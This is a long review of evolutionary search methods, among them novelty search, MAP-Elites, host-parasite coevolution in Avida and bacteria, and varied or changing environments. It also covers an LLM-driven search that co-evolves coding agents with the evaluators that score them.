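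In experiments on several learning tasks, Risi and colleagues found that novelty search discovered behaviours that could serve as stepping stones to learning, while fitness-based search missed them. An animal that changes its choices at all behaves differently from one that always turns left, so it earns a high novelty score even at the stage when it eats less.

### Where novelty search fails

Novelty is a useful reward only if being different requires some skill. Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard map, so that robots could drive out into empty space. A robot could then earn a high score by stopping at some new spot outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs. Objective-based search reached it in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference, so going back to the objective would not have helped.

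Describing behavior with more measurements slows novelty search less than one would expect. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run, giving 400 numbers instead of two, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly. They attribute this to NEAT, which tries small networks first, because complicated aimless wandering usually needs a larger one. However, *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that too detailed a description can send the search into regions unrelated to the task.

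Novelty search sometimes does little better than random sampling. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) counted the distinct group behaviours in collections of controllers produced by each method. On average, novelty search found only slightly more, and when an image-recognition network described the behaviours, random sampling always found more.

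Another objection is that the designer's knowledge still enters through the choice of what to measure. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that what novelty search explores depends on the beliefs of whoever wrote the behaviour measure. The maze experiments support this. They recorded each robot's final position, which is a very convenient measure when the goal is also a position. When Lehman and Stanley instead described each robot by its fitness value, which is the same for all places at the same distance from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard map.

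However, the measure can be very crude. In another test they laid a four-by-four grid over the maze and recorded only the square where the robot stopped. Novelty search still solved the maze, in about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as before. So the designer has to know which differences matter but doesn't need to know the route, which is usually the unknown part of a hard problem.

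Some researchers have tried to automate the choice of behaviour measure. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) used a general procedure to generate measures. A weighted version explored behaviour in much the same pattern as a measure made for the task, but searched the high-fitness region slightly less. In *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021), the system learns the measure instead.

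Ignoring the objective slows search most visibly on a task without deception. Weise and colleagues changed Doerr's algorithm to count how often each score has come up and keep whichever of parent and copy has the rarer score, high or low. On the trap function, the number of trials grew roughly as $n^2 \ln n$, which is on the order of 10,000 for 50 bits instead of 10⁸⁵. But because the changed algorithm treats high and low scores alike, the trap is equivalent to the easy problem where every correct bit earns a point. It takes just as long on the easy problem, which the ordinary algorithm solves in about 440 trials.

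*NOVELEAT* (Dinh and Wilikofsky, 2012), a small student project, hints at the same pattern in robots. It evolved robots to collect lights, starting with novelty search and later switching to an objective. In a room without inner walls, using the objective alone was faster than this combination. Adding walls was supposed to make the task deceptive, but the two methods then reached about the same fitness, so this isn't much evidence for either side.

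Novelty search is also poor at refining solutions, because once a robot can walk, a slightly better walk is hardly new. The usual remedy is to reward both novelty and progress toward the objective, commonly with a weighted sum of the two scores, as *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the combination found more exact ones. The weights can also evolve, as in *New Pathways in Coevolutionary Computation* (2024), where a second population of scoring rules evolved alongside the solutions, each rule mixing distance to the goal with novelty. This did far better than a standard fitness function and compared well with novelty search.

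### Minimal criteria and MAP-Elites

Living things survive in very different ways, but every lineage that lasts has reproduced. Lehman and Stanley modelled minimal criteria novelty search on this fact, introducing the method in 2010 for worlds that put too few limits on behaviour. The researcher sets a test, and only candidates that pass it can get a novelty score. In the maze with missing walls, the test might be to finish inside the original boundary, so candidates would get no score for the easy novelty of ending up outside it. Some early candidates must be able to pass the test, because if none do, they all score the same and the reward is sparse again.

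MAP-Elites keeps the objective but makes candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. It divides behaviour into types, or cells, and stores the best candidate found so far in each. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) analyses a simple version. In each round, the algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its candidate, and works out which cell the copy belongs to. If that cell is empty, the algorithm stores the copy there, whatever its score. Otherwise, the copy replaces the stored candidate only if it scores at least as well.

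Bossek and Sudholt solve the trap by sorting bit strings into cells by their number of 1s. A 50-bit string with forty-nine 1s has the lowest score, so under ordinary selection it would lose to almost any other string. Here it has its own cell, so it survives until one of its copies gains the last 1. Their proof implies that the algorithm fills all 51 cells, including the target's, within about 62,000 trials on average.

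It works this well only because the cells fit the problem. Bossek and Sudholt point out that swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 at some positions would invalidate the proof. If the target had twenty-five 1s in particular places, it would share its cell with about 126 trillion other strings, and the reward within that cell would again point away from the target.

Well-chosen cells can help on more serious problems too. The set cover problem is to find the cheapest collection of sets that together contain all of $m$ elements. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves that MAP-Elites, with candidates sorted into cells by how many elements they cover, finds a full cover costing less than $\ln m + 1$ times the cheapest in expected polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

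Researchers have used this kind of search to help a six-legged robot quickly find a new gait after losing a leg, and it also produced a robot that walked on its elbows. A related system, Go-Explore, played *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rare rewards and many ways to die. According to Quanta Magazine, the system stored every new combination of location and possessions that the character reached, along with the actions that led there. It then returned to a stored state, tried random actions, and saved whatever was new. It beat the human world record without being rewarded for picking up keys or nearing the end of the labyrinth.

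None of these methods changed the environment. The hard maze's walls and the robots' sensors and mutations were the same in the 39 runs where novelty search succeeded and the 37 where objective-based search failed. Changing what earned reward was enough to widen the range of solutions that evolution found, although a researcher still had to decide which differences in behaviour should count.

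## How rewards unrelated to the target can build its parts

A researcher can also leave the selection rule unchanged and add rewards to the environment. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) describes experiments in which the experimenters scattered rewards around a maze and ignored the objective. This approach solved the mazes more often and sooner than novelty search did.

The case for richer environments rests on the claim that other rewards and pressures can bring a population to a target it would never reach if only the target were rewarded. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) makes a similar claim for simulated bodies that learn by trial and error instead of evolving. With a deliberately simple reward and very varied terrain, the bodies learned to jump, crouch and turn, although none of these was rewarded directly.

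Jumping is hardly unrelated to getting past a hurdle, though, so the word "unrelated" needs some care. It can mean at least three things:

- *Component rewards* pay for pieces of the target. The simpler logic functions in the EQU experiments are an example.
- *Shared-part rewards* pay for a different activity that happens to use some of the same parts.
- *No-bonus pressures* give the target no extra pay at all. It earns the same as much easier alternatives, and whatever moves the population toward it has to come from somewhere else.

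The EQU experiments are good evidence for component rewards. The other two versions of the claim are bolder and need evidence of their own.

### Co-option and the feather

Shared-part rewards work through co-option, in which a part that evolved for one function takes on another. For example, two of the small bones that carry sound through the mammalian ear were once part of the reptile jaw. Biologists also call co-option exaptation, a word that *Adaptation and Exaptation* traces to Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba in the early 1980s.

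Suppose a trait increases fitness because it does job A. Selection spreads the trait and removes mutations that damage it for as long as A is useful. Other mutations produce variants that do A about equally well. Eventually one of these variants, perhaps after a change in conditions, also has a small useful effect on job B. Selection can then improve the trait for B, whether or not it continues to do A. Fitness doesn't have to fall at any step, even if early forms of the trait were useless for B.

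Feathers are the standard example. *The origin and early evolution of feathers* (Xu and Barrett, 2025) gives the order in which they appeared among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes the ancestors of birds. The earliest were single filaments, probably used for insulation, camouflage or display. Branched feathers came next, then feathers with flat, symmetrical vanes, and then feathers with the asymmetrical vanes typical of flight feathers. All of these appeared before birds did. A coat of filaments gives no lift, so selection for flight can't explain how feathers began.

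Flight probably doesn't explain the first vaned feathers either. *The wings before the bird* modelled the feathered arms of various dinosaurs and found that most fell short of the minimum for powered flight, or even for flapping to help the animal run up steep slopes. *Caudipteryx* had arm feathers more than 10 centimetres long, but their symmetrical vanes would have been unstable in moving air. Display or brooding seems a likelier use. *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs* suggests another use, startling insects out of hiding. In its experiments, grasshoppers fled from a robotic dinosaur more often when it had proto-wings.

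So the order in which the forms of feather appeared is much better established than the reasons they evolved. Even the origin of feathers is disputed. Xu and Barrett describe one hypothesis that places it about 245 million years ago, in an ancestor that dinosaurs shared with the flying pterosaurs, and another that places it much later, among theropods.

### Two foods and two enzymes

Researchers can control the reward in experiments with bacteria and repeat them. In *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion*, Szappanos, Fritzemeier and colleagues (2016) used two chemicals that the gut bacterium *E. coli* normally can't live on, propylene glycol and ethylene glycol. Among about 100 billion ordinary cells, they found no mutant that could grow on either.

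They then tried a strain that mutates about a thousand times faster. Roughly 1.5 cells per billion could grow on propylene glycol, but still none could grow on ethylene glycol. When they started from cells that had already adapted to propylene glycol, about 4 per billion could grow on ethylene glycol. Szappanos and colleagues estimated the increase at 100-fold or more.

Bacteria that make a lot of the enzyme FucO can live on propylene glycol. To live on ethylene glycol, they need both extra FucO and extra AldA, a second enzyme. A bacterium that adapts to propylene glycol is therefore rewarded for one of the two changes it needs to live on ethylene glycol, even though it can't live on ethylene glycol yet.

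### Parasites and EQU

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested a selection pressure in Avida that gave no bonus for more complex functions. They replaced the rising rewards of the earlier EQU experiments with a single resource that a host could get by performing any of the nine functions. A host that performed EQU therefore got no more of the resource than one that performed NOT, and might copy itself more slowly because of the extra work. The first host performed only NOT.

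Half of the runs included parasites, which were also self-copying programs. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. Each population had room for 14,400 hosts and ran for about 7,900 generations of the original host.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations in the earlier experiment with rising rewards, but the population sizes and run lengths differ too much for a direct comparison.

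Hosts without parasites also became a little more complex. They started with one of the two simplest functions that could feed them, so random change could hardly make them simpler. Parasites drove complexity much higher, and it isn't obvious why, because hosts and parasites could have alternated between NOT and NAND forever. A host can escape a NOT parasite by switching to NAND, which is just as simple, and NAND was the first new function to appear in the vast majority of cases. A hard function also protects no better than an easy one, since a parasite that performs EQU can infect any host that performs EQU.

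Zaman and colleagues explain the rise by what they call the parasites' memory:

1. Hosts perform NOT, and parasites that perform NOT spread.
2. A mutant host that performs NAND instead escapes them and becomes common.
3. Some hosts still perform NOT, so a parasite that performs both functions does better than one that has switched to NAND.
4. Returning to NOT no longer protects a host. It needs a function that few parasites perform, and most of the remaining ones take more NANDs.

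The parasites did become generalists, often with four or five functions each, while most hosts performed only one. Zaman and colleagues also measured, for each function, the share of parasites that could not infect a host performing it. As the runs went on, the functions that gave hosts the most protection were increasingly complex ones. EQU still earned no extra food, but it now gave hosts good protection from parasites.

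### What the controls rule out

Four further treatments changed what the hosts faced.

| Treatment | Compared with coevolving parasites | Compared with no parasites |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites removed halfway | Less complex | More complex |
| Parasites frozen at their halfway mix | Less complex | More complex |
| Parasite history replayed from an earlier run | Less complex | More complex |
| One host against one parasite, in turn | Less complex | No detectable difference |

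Hosts whose parasites were removed ended up with much simpler functions than hosts that kept theirs. The hosts had therefore not simply found better ways of living that would have lasted without parasites.

In the frozen treatment, new hosts faced a varied set of parasites that could multiply but not evolve. This raised complexity only part of the way, so variety among parasites is not the whole explanation. In the replay treatment, the parasites changed over time, but they followed a record of an earlier run and couldn't respond to the hosts in front of them. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the parasites have to respond to the hosts, not just change. The replay supports this only weakly, because 30 of its host populations drove the parasites extinct, compared with 12 in the original runs, and some of the shortfall in complexity may come from hosts that had no parasites left. This is less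 of a problem in the frozen treatment, where only three of 49 runs lost their parasites.

In the one-against-one design, the researchers picked a single mutant host that resisted the parasite, then a single mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds. Defences and counter-defences still alternated, but no older hosts remained, so a parasite gained nothing from being able to infect them. This design had no detectable effect on complexity, which is the best evidence for the memory explanation.

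In other runs, the hosts started with EQU. Parasites at first made them simpler, because simple functions were the easiest escape. Complexity then settled at about the same level as in the runs that started with NOT. Selection by parasites favours any host function that the parasites don't cover, and hosts become complex because only two of the nine functions are of the simplest kind.

Parasites also changed what mutations could do. Zaman and colleagues tried every possible single-instruction change in the most common host of each population. Changes that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller but remained when they compared hosts that performed exactly the same functions. Presumably, the lineages that survived were those that could switch functions with a single mutation.

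### Other parasites and other opponents

*How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) describes a much simpler model that also produced more complex hosts once it included parasites, but in some runs complexity later collapsed.

Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, studied a real parasite, the virus phage λ. It normally enters *E. coli* through the surface protein LamB. In about a quarter of laboratory populations, it evolves the four mutations it needs to use another protein, OmpF. Meanwhile, the bacteria evolve resistance by making less LamB. Gupta and colleagues traced the virus's evolution in one population and found that the first mutation helped only against the original bacteria, while the second helped only against resistant ones.

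When they reran the process, three of 12 virus populations that started with the original bacteria evolved to use OmpF, and none of 12 that started with resistant bacteria did. Those two counts alone could easily differ by chance, but at the established rate of one in four, 12 failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Pressure that is useless early on can still be very effective later. When the virus started one or two mutations short of using OmpF, 16 of 24 populations evolved the ability with resistant bacteria.

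A memory of old opponents also matters when a language model makes the changes. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model rewrote programs to beat earlier winners. When new programs faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) fell by 77%. Over the rounds, the winners also beat or tied a growing share of human-written programs they had never met. This happened even when each program faced only the latest winner, so the longer memory may not explain the broader skill. The human-written programs were also a closely related test, since the winners had evolved by fighting other Core War programs.

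### Does the target have to pay?

The argument for unrelated rewards depends on four conditions. The target must consist of parts that have other uses, and the environment must reward enough of those uses. Selection must keep the parts working until they are combined. The finished target must then be rewarded enough to survive.

People often leave out that both experiments also rewarded the target itself. Lenski and colleagues checked the 23 mutations that completed EQU in their successful populations. Twenty of them damaged at least one other logic function, and 20 would have lowered fitness if EQU had earned nothing. In Zaman and colleagues' runs, EQU was rewarded as much as any other function. Both experiments support the view that other rewards and pressures can bring a population to a target, but neither gives much reason to expect a population to keep a complicated target that earns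 nothing.

The need to keep a part working can also be a problem, because the best form for one job may be poor for another. *Caudipteryx*'s symmetrical feathers, for example, may have been excellent for display but poor for flight.

### How unrelated is unrelated?

If the rewards and the target use the same parts, a sceptic can reasonably say they are related. Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, give an idea of how much this matters. They took the 51 chemical reactions at the core of *E. coli*'s metabolism and computed which of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible subsets could support life on each of ten foods. They then checked how many minimal metabolisms, which fail on their food if they lose any one reaction, could also support life on at least one of the other nine.

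| Food | Minimal metabolisms | Also viable on another food |
|---|---|---|
| Fructose | 146 | 100% |
| Glucose | 161 | 96% |
| Malate | 456 | 39% |
| Acetate | 76 | 21% |
| α-Ketoglutarate | 970 | 8% |

Fructose scores 100% because every metabolism that can live on fructose can also live on glucose. Whether a metabolism can also use a second food depends partly on how chemically similar the two foods are. Fructose and glucose are closely related chemically, as are ethylene glycol and propylene glycol.

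The sceptic is therefore right that these rewards have something to do with the target. A reward for keeping warm has a different purpose from flight, but the two share some of the same mechanisms. The weaker claim is still worth making, because evolution can use an overlap that nobody knows about. It is harder for an engineer to choose helpful rewards in advance, because that requires knowing where the overlaps are.

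### Has the design moved into the world?

Another objection is that a rich environment hides the designer's work. The researcher builds a world in which a simple reward is enough, instead of writing a clever reward function. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) openly treats this as a technique called environment shaping. Its example is an agent that must pick up an axe, hunt a deer and eat. Random actions almost never complete the sequence, so the researchers designed a series of three training worlds to push the agent toward states with high reward. This shortens the search much as rewarding blocks of the 50-bit string does, and the designer has to know which steps lead to the target.

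Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, argue that most of the human effort in training simulated robots goes into such choices. They took standard training tasks and undid one choice at a time. A humanoid scored 7,554 with every choice in place and 5,237 with a sparse reward. It scored 67 when its outputs drove the motors directly, without a hand-designed way of turning them into movements, and 0 with unprocessed observations. On that task, the designers had put far more of their knowledge into the robot's motor control and observations than into its reward. The balance varies by task, since a robotic hand in the same tests scored 0 with a sparse reward. These robots learned instead of evolving, but the question of where designers put their knowledge also applies to evolution.

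Zaman and colleagues did write the list of nine functions, make EQU a way to get food, and make infection depend on shared functions. But hosts without parasites had the same list and the same food, and they never evolved EQU. The list alone therefore can't explain the result, and nobody had to work out which functions should come before EQU. The objection is strongest when the designer lays out the steps, as in the hunting task, and weaker when the designer supplies only the possibilities and the opponents.

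### How often nothing useful evolves

Published examples are mostly successes, which makes co-option look more reliable than it is. Mammals have kept warm with fur for well over 100 million years, but no lineage has turned fur into a wing. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes an impressive success in one population of digital organisms, which evolved a way of counting their steps although counting was only indirectly related to fitness.

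Better estimates come from studies that count the failures. Even with parasites, 33 of Zaman and colleagues' 50 populations never evolved EQU. Hosseini and Wagner's figures, combined across all ten foods, show that 54% of the minimal metabolisms could live only on the food that defined them. Larger metabolisms could more often live on other foods because they had spare reactions.

Szappanos and colleagues tested this for particular targets in a computer model of the whole *E. coli* metabolism. They listed 538 pairs of new reactions that allow growth on some new food only when both are present. In 40% of the pairs, one reaction alone allowed growth on a different food, so it could spread before the other appeared. But many of these pairs led to the same few foods, so of the 118 foods that required two new reactions, only about ten could be reached by steps that each allowed growth on a new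 food. The researchers think these figures are probably underestimates, because biologists don't know all the reactions or all the environments.

A reward is therefore much more likely to build something useful for at least one other task than to help with a particular task chosen in advance. Szappanos and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is the lack of the right series of environments, each arriving when the bacteria are ready for it. An environment that offers several new foods at once could avoid this problem, because the bacteria could start using them in whatever order works.

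## Which features of an environment widen what evolves

Offering several foods at once is one way to make an environment richer. A researcher can also enlarge the world, give its inhabitants better senses, vary the terrain, change the conditions over time, add patterns for the inhabitants to exploit, or let the standard of success change as candidates improve. There is no reason to expect these changes to have the same effect.

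### Size and senses

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard (2025) used a grid world to study the first two. Agents need water, energy and biomass (the raw material for new bodies). An agent that has collected enough can produce a child, which gets a copy of its parent's small neural network with random changes to the weights. Agents don't learn during their lives, so they have no inner reward, and there is no fitness function, which leaves the resources they find as the only rewards.

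The main experiments used a map of sea and beach. Agents that wander onto the beach and can't find their way back die for lack of water, and their biomass stays there. In one typical run, this nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land within 50,000 time steps. The sea gradually ran out of biomass, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps, although the beach held a huge supply for any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and count it as having evolved when the loose biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak.

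Agents in some populations had a compass, a sensor that detects which of four directions the agent is facing. Each combination of world size and compass (present or absent) had four runs of up to two million steps.

| Width of world (cells) | Starting agents | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
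| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four runs is a small sample, so they also compared 192 runs at two of the sizes. At any given moment, a population that had not yet mined was about six times as likely to start in a 512-wide world as in a 128-wide one. It was about 35 times as likely to start mining if it had a compass, although the margin of error runs from 14 to 89. Populations in the 128-wide worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the 512-wide worlds.

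A larger world didn't make up for the lack of a compass. In the largest worlds, all four populations without one survived to the end, but only one ever mined. Large worlds made mining more dependable but not more thorough. The first episode of mining removed 11 to 16% of the loose biomass on land in the largest worlds with compasses, and about 80% in the two smallest worlds where mining occurred, presumably because a bigger beach stretches further from the water.

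Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves differently from several small ones with the same total area. They divided that area and the same number of starting agents into four worlds 512 wide, 16 worlds 256 wide, or 64 worlds 128 wide. When agents had compasses, mining evolved in all four large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones. It was unreliable in the small worlds, many of which died out. World size therefore does matter, but this test measures how reliably each world produces mining. Someone who needs only one population that can mine could run 64 small worlds and keep the successes.

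A larger environment seems to help mainly by supporting more agents. On a 256-wide beach, it made no difference whether a run began with 128 agents or 8,192, because the population settled at a similar level within 50,000 steps. More food raised the population, which peaked at about 1,600 when one cell in 16 started with biomass and at about 5,400 when half did. Mining also evolved more consistently with more biomass. A larger population produces more mutations and is less likely to go extinct early. Bejjani and colleagues also suggest that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large map, which gives alternatives time to develop. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that nobody yet knows whether something like a virtual octopus would need a huge world or just a small, well-designed one.

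One study tested vision in an all-water world where agents could kill their neighbours and eat the remains. In 512-wide worlds, agents that could see a 7 × 7 patch around them had an average population of about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for agents with only a compass. The agents that could see moved less, ate more, and attacked a third as often but with twice as many kills per attack. Seeing a 3 × 3 patch was hardly better than seeing nothing, and a 9 × 9 patch was no better than 7 × 7. These agents had no memory, so seeing something further away rarely changed what they should do next.

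How useful a sense is also depends on the map's layout. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and all eight populations with compasses mined. No such simple rule works on maps with a lake or a channel, and three of eight populations died out there.

None of this supports the bolder claims about unrelated rewards, because food on the beach directly rewards agents for fetching it. Size and senses only changed whether a population could reach a reward that was already there.

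### Variety of terrain

Varied terrain is the oldest of these ideas in simulated robotics. Nicolas Heess and colleagues used it in 2017 to train the bodies that learned to jump and crouch. In 2019, POET, a system by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, evolved obstacle courses alongside the two-legged walkers that had to cross them. LLM-POET (2024) uses language models to evolve the environments.

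*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to programs that train robots. An evolving AI agent wrote the inner reward from which a simulated four-legged robot learned, and the search scored the agent on how well the robot walked forward. The task stayed the same in half of the searches, while in the other half an obstacle in the robot's path grew as the search went on. Afterwards, the researchers asked the evolved agents to write rewards for jumping, which neither kind of search had scored.

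All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without. The average score rose from 0.31 to 0.37, and the results varied much less. With only five searches on each side, the difference in how many led to jumping could easily be due to chance. An obstacle in the path is also a fairly strong hint to jump.

### Changing conditions

A common argument for changing the environment is that a population stuck on a low fitness peak might escape if the landscape shifted. Most studies had tested only one pair of alternating environments, but *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) tested 105 pairs.

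The digital organisms are rows of cells that share a network of genes. As an organism develops, the genes switch on and off in each cell, and the successive states of the row form a two-dimensional pattern. Fitness is how closely this pattern matches a target. The target switched between two patterns every 300 generations in the changing runs and stayed the same in the control runs.

Changing the target raised the average fitness of populations but had no consistent effect on the best fitness any individual reached. For some pairs of targets, populations with changing targets found better solutions than populations with only one target, but for other pairs they did worse on both targets.

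Neither the difficulty of the targets nor the overlap between them explained the difference in best fitness. Petak and colleagues then took the best individual just before a switch, mutated it many times, and scored the mutants on the next target. In the pair of targets where switching helped most, many mutants scored better than their parent on the new target. In the pair where it hurt most, almost no mutation changed the score. The population had solved the first pattern perfectly but was on a wide, low plateau for the second. Some populations ended up with a worse starting point than random genomes would have given them. Petak and colleagues say the first environment "deceived" these populations. Here, the deceptive reward led them to a region where reward was sparse.

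They also tried a cruder way of moving populations off their fitness peaks. Whenever the target would have changed, they kept it fixed and gave every individual a burst of random mutations instead. Fitness fell sharply each time, but in 13 of the 15 landscapes the populations ended up fitter than undisturbed ones. The bursts of mutation therefore improved fitness more dependably than a changing environment did.

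Changing environments also had benefits that the best score does not capture. Populations that evolved in them were less sensitive to mutation, which suggests that they had found wider peaks. In two of the 15 pairs studied in detail, the organisms evolved to produce either target depending on the starting state of the row. Some of them could also produce the right pattern from starting states they had not encountered before. They appear to have evolved something close to the general rule behind the targets, which no single target required.

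### How fast conditions change

The speed at which an environment changes also affects what evolves. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved Avida populations for about 30,000 generations in an environment that switched between two states about every 3, 30 or 300 generations. Each state rewarded one set of logic functions and penalised the functions that the other rewarded.

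At the end, the researchers took the most common genome from each population, tried every variant one or two mutations away, more than three million in all, and counted those perfectly suited to the opposite state. The median was about 45,800 when the environment switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it switched every 300, and 1 when it never switched. Populations in the fastest-switching environment had evolved genomes that were a short mutational distance from solutions to the other state, so selection could find one again quickly.

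This amounts to a memory of past environments, and it didn't help with anything new. Kumawat and colleagues moved the evolved organisms to a world that rewarded 127 unfamiliar functions. When every population had the same fixed mutation rate, the environment they had come from made no detectable difference.

Differences appeared when the mutation rate itself could evolve:

| Where the organisms came from | New functions evolved (median) |
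|---|---|
| Switching every 30 generations | about 42 |
| The original ancestor, with no earlier evolution | 30 |
| Switching every 3 generations | about 18 |

Organisms from constant environments also did worse than the ancestor. Selection there had reduced the mutation rate to less than a hundredth of the rate in populations whose environment switched every 30 generations, and very fast switching had a similar effect. The same differences appeared when the researchers copied the evolved mutation rates into organisms from the fixed-rate experiments, and disappeared when they gave all the organisms the ancestor's rate.

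The right speed of change widened what these populations could evolve later, but only through the mutation rate, which a researcher can set by hand. Together with the bursts of mutation in Petak and colleagues' work, this suggests that much of the general benefit of a changing environment comes from extra variation. A changing environment can also produce a genome that switches quickly between previously evolved solutions, but this more specific benefit requires environmental states that recur. Switching at random among 64 states produced almost none of it.

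### Patterns that a simple habit can exploit

Learning is useful when conditions differ between generations but stay the same within a lifetime. *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such conditions are enough for learning to evolve.

In one experiment, Avida organisms started at the beginning of winding trails of nutrients. Each nutrient carried a number that an organism could sense. One number always meant "straight on", and two others meant "turn left" and "turn right", but the system chose those two at random for every organism. An organism therefore couldn't inherit their meaning and had to try a turn, notice whether it had left the trail, and remember the result. Organisms gained credit for each new nutrient they reached and lost credit for every step off the trail.

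All four environments in the first experiment had these features. They differed only in how each trail began.

| Start of the trail | Populations that evolved to finish it (of 50) | Of these, by learning |
|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 |
| First turn left, second right | 13 | 5 |
| First turns predictable from the number of nutrients before them | 23 | 3 |
| First turns random | 0 | 0 |

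With a random start, no population got past the first turn. Learning helps only when an organism can already move, sense, turn, get back to the trail and store a number, and these abilities are of little use until several of them work together. A predictable first turn rewards an organism that turns right at the correct place. Selection can keep that habit and build on it, even though it is useless as a general solution.

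Learning evolved from fixed habits here, but those habits also held it back. Most populations that finished the trail used what Pontes and colleagues call error recovery. They always turned the same way, and if that led off the trail, they stepped back and turned the other way. This scored around 80% without using memory. Learners scored 97% or more, but many populations never evolved learning because error recovery already worked so well.

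Pontes and colleagues made the task harder by swapping the two turn signals near the end of the trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn the signals, and 10 of those could do it repeatedly on any trail. None of the 200 populations in the first experiment had evolved this full ability. Pontes and colleagues take this as evidence that organisms evolve to relearn only if their environment demands it. But at a rate of 10 in 900, one would expect only about two cases in 200 populations, so finding none is weak evidence. The learners from the first experiment provide stronger evidence, because they made wrong turns when the researchers swapped their signals and had to fall back on error recovery.

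### Standards that adapt

Of these experiments, only the ones with predators judged candidates by a standard that responded to them. Parasites also respond to their hosts, as in the Avida runs where they drove hosts to evolve EQU. Iacob and colleagues sought a similar effect in a search where a language model rewrites programs. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis, the biologist Leigh Van Valen's idea that a species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

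The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves agents that do a job, such as writing code, together with evaluators that judge their work. It runs in stages:

1. Within a stage, one evaluator stays fixed and scores every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers to the evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the stage, a challenger takes over if it did better on those examples.
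4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and rescores old agents as it returns to them.

Without the last step, the ranking of agents hardly changed when the evaluator changed, so the new standard had little influence on the search.

On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best coder from the Red Queen search passed 82.1% of the tasks held back for testing, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. The two were about level at equal search cost, but the fixed search then stopped improving. The fixed search used only the benchmark's own tests, while the Red Queen search added a code reviewer and let it evolve, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes. Each figure also comes from a single search.

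With about the same search resources, the same approach produced AI-written research papers that a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 39% of the time, up from 22%. But the reviewers disagreed widely. One reviewer's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 43%, while the strictest reviewer's rose from 1% to 2%. No human reviewed the papers. On mathematical proofs, the best all-round agent scored 3.73 out of 7 with or without evolving evaluators. A specialist from a longer search scored 4.33, but one of its three graders came from the same search. Without that grader, it scored 4.03, about the same as a hand-designed system.

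Evolving the evaluator also made it possible to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. Reviewers from the fixed search accepted these at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate but was somewhat less accurate overall.

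The fixed examples limit how far such a standard can move. No fixed examples limited Avida's parasites, which could evolve into anything that still infected a host.

### Worlds that stayed simple

Evolution can produce very little even in a changing environment with no fitness function. *Genesis* (2026) describes a simulation where agents only had to survive the physical constraints of their world, and their complexity levelled off. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), from the same project, reports that feedback from the environment was not enough to get past this plateau. With environmental feedback alone, real runs looked like sham runs, in which the mechanism under test was present but had no effect.

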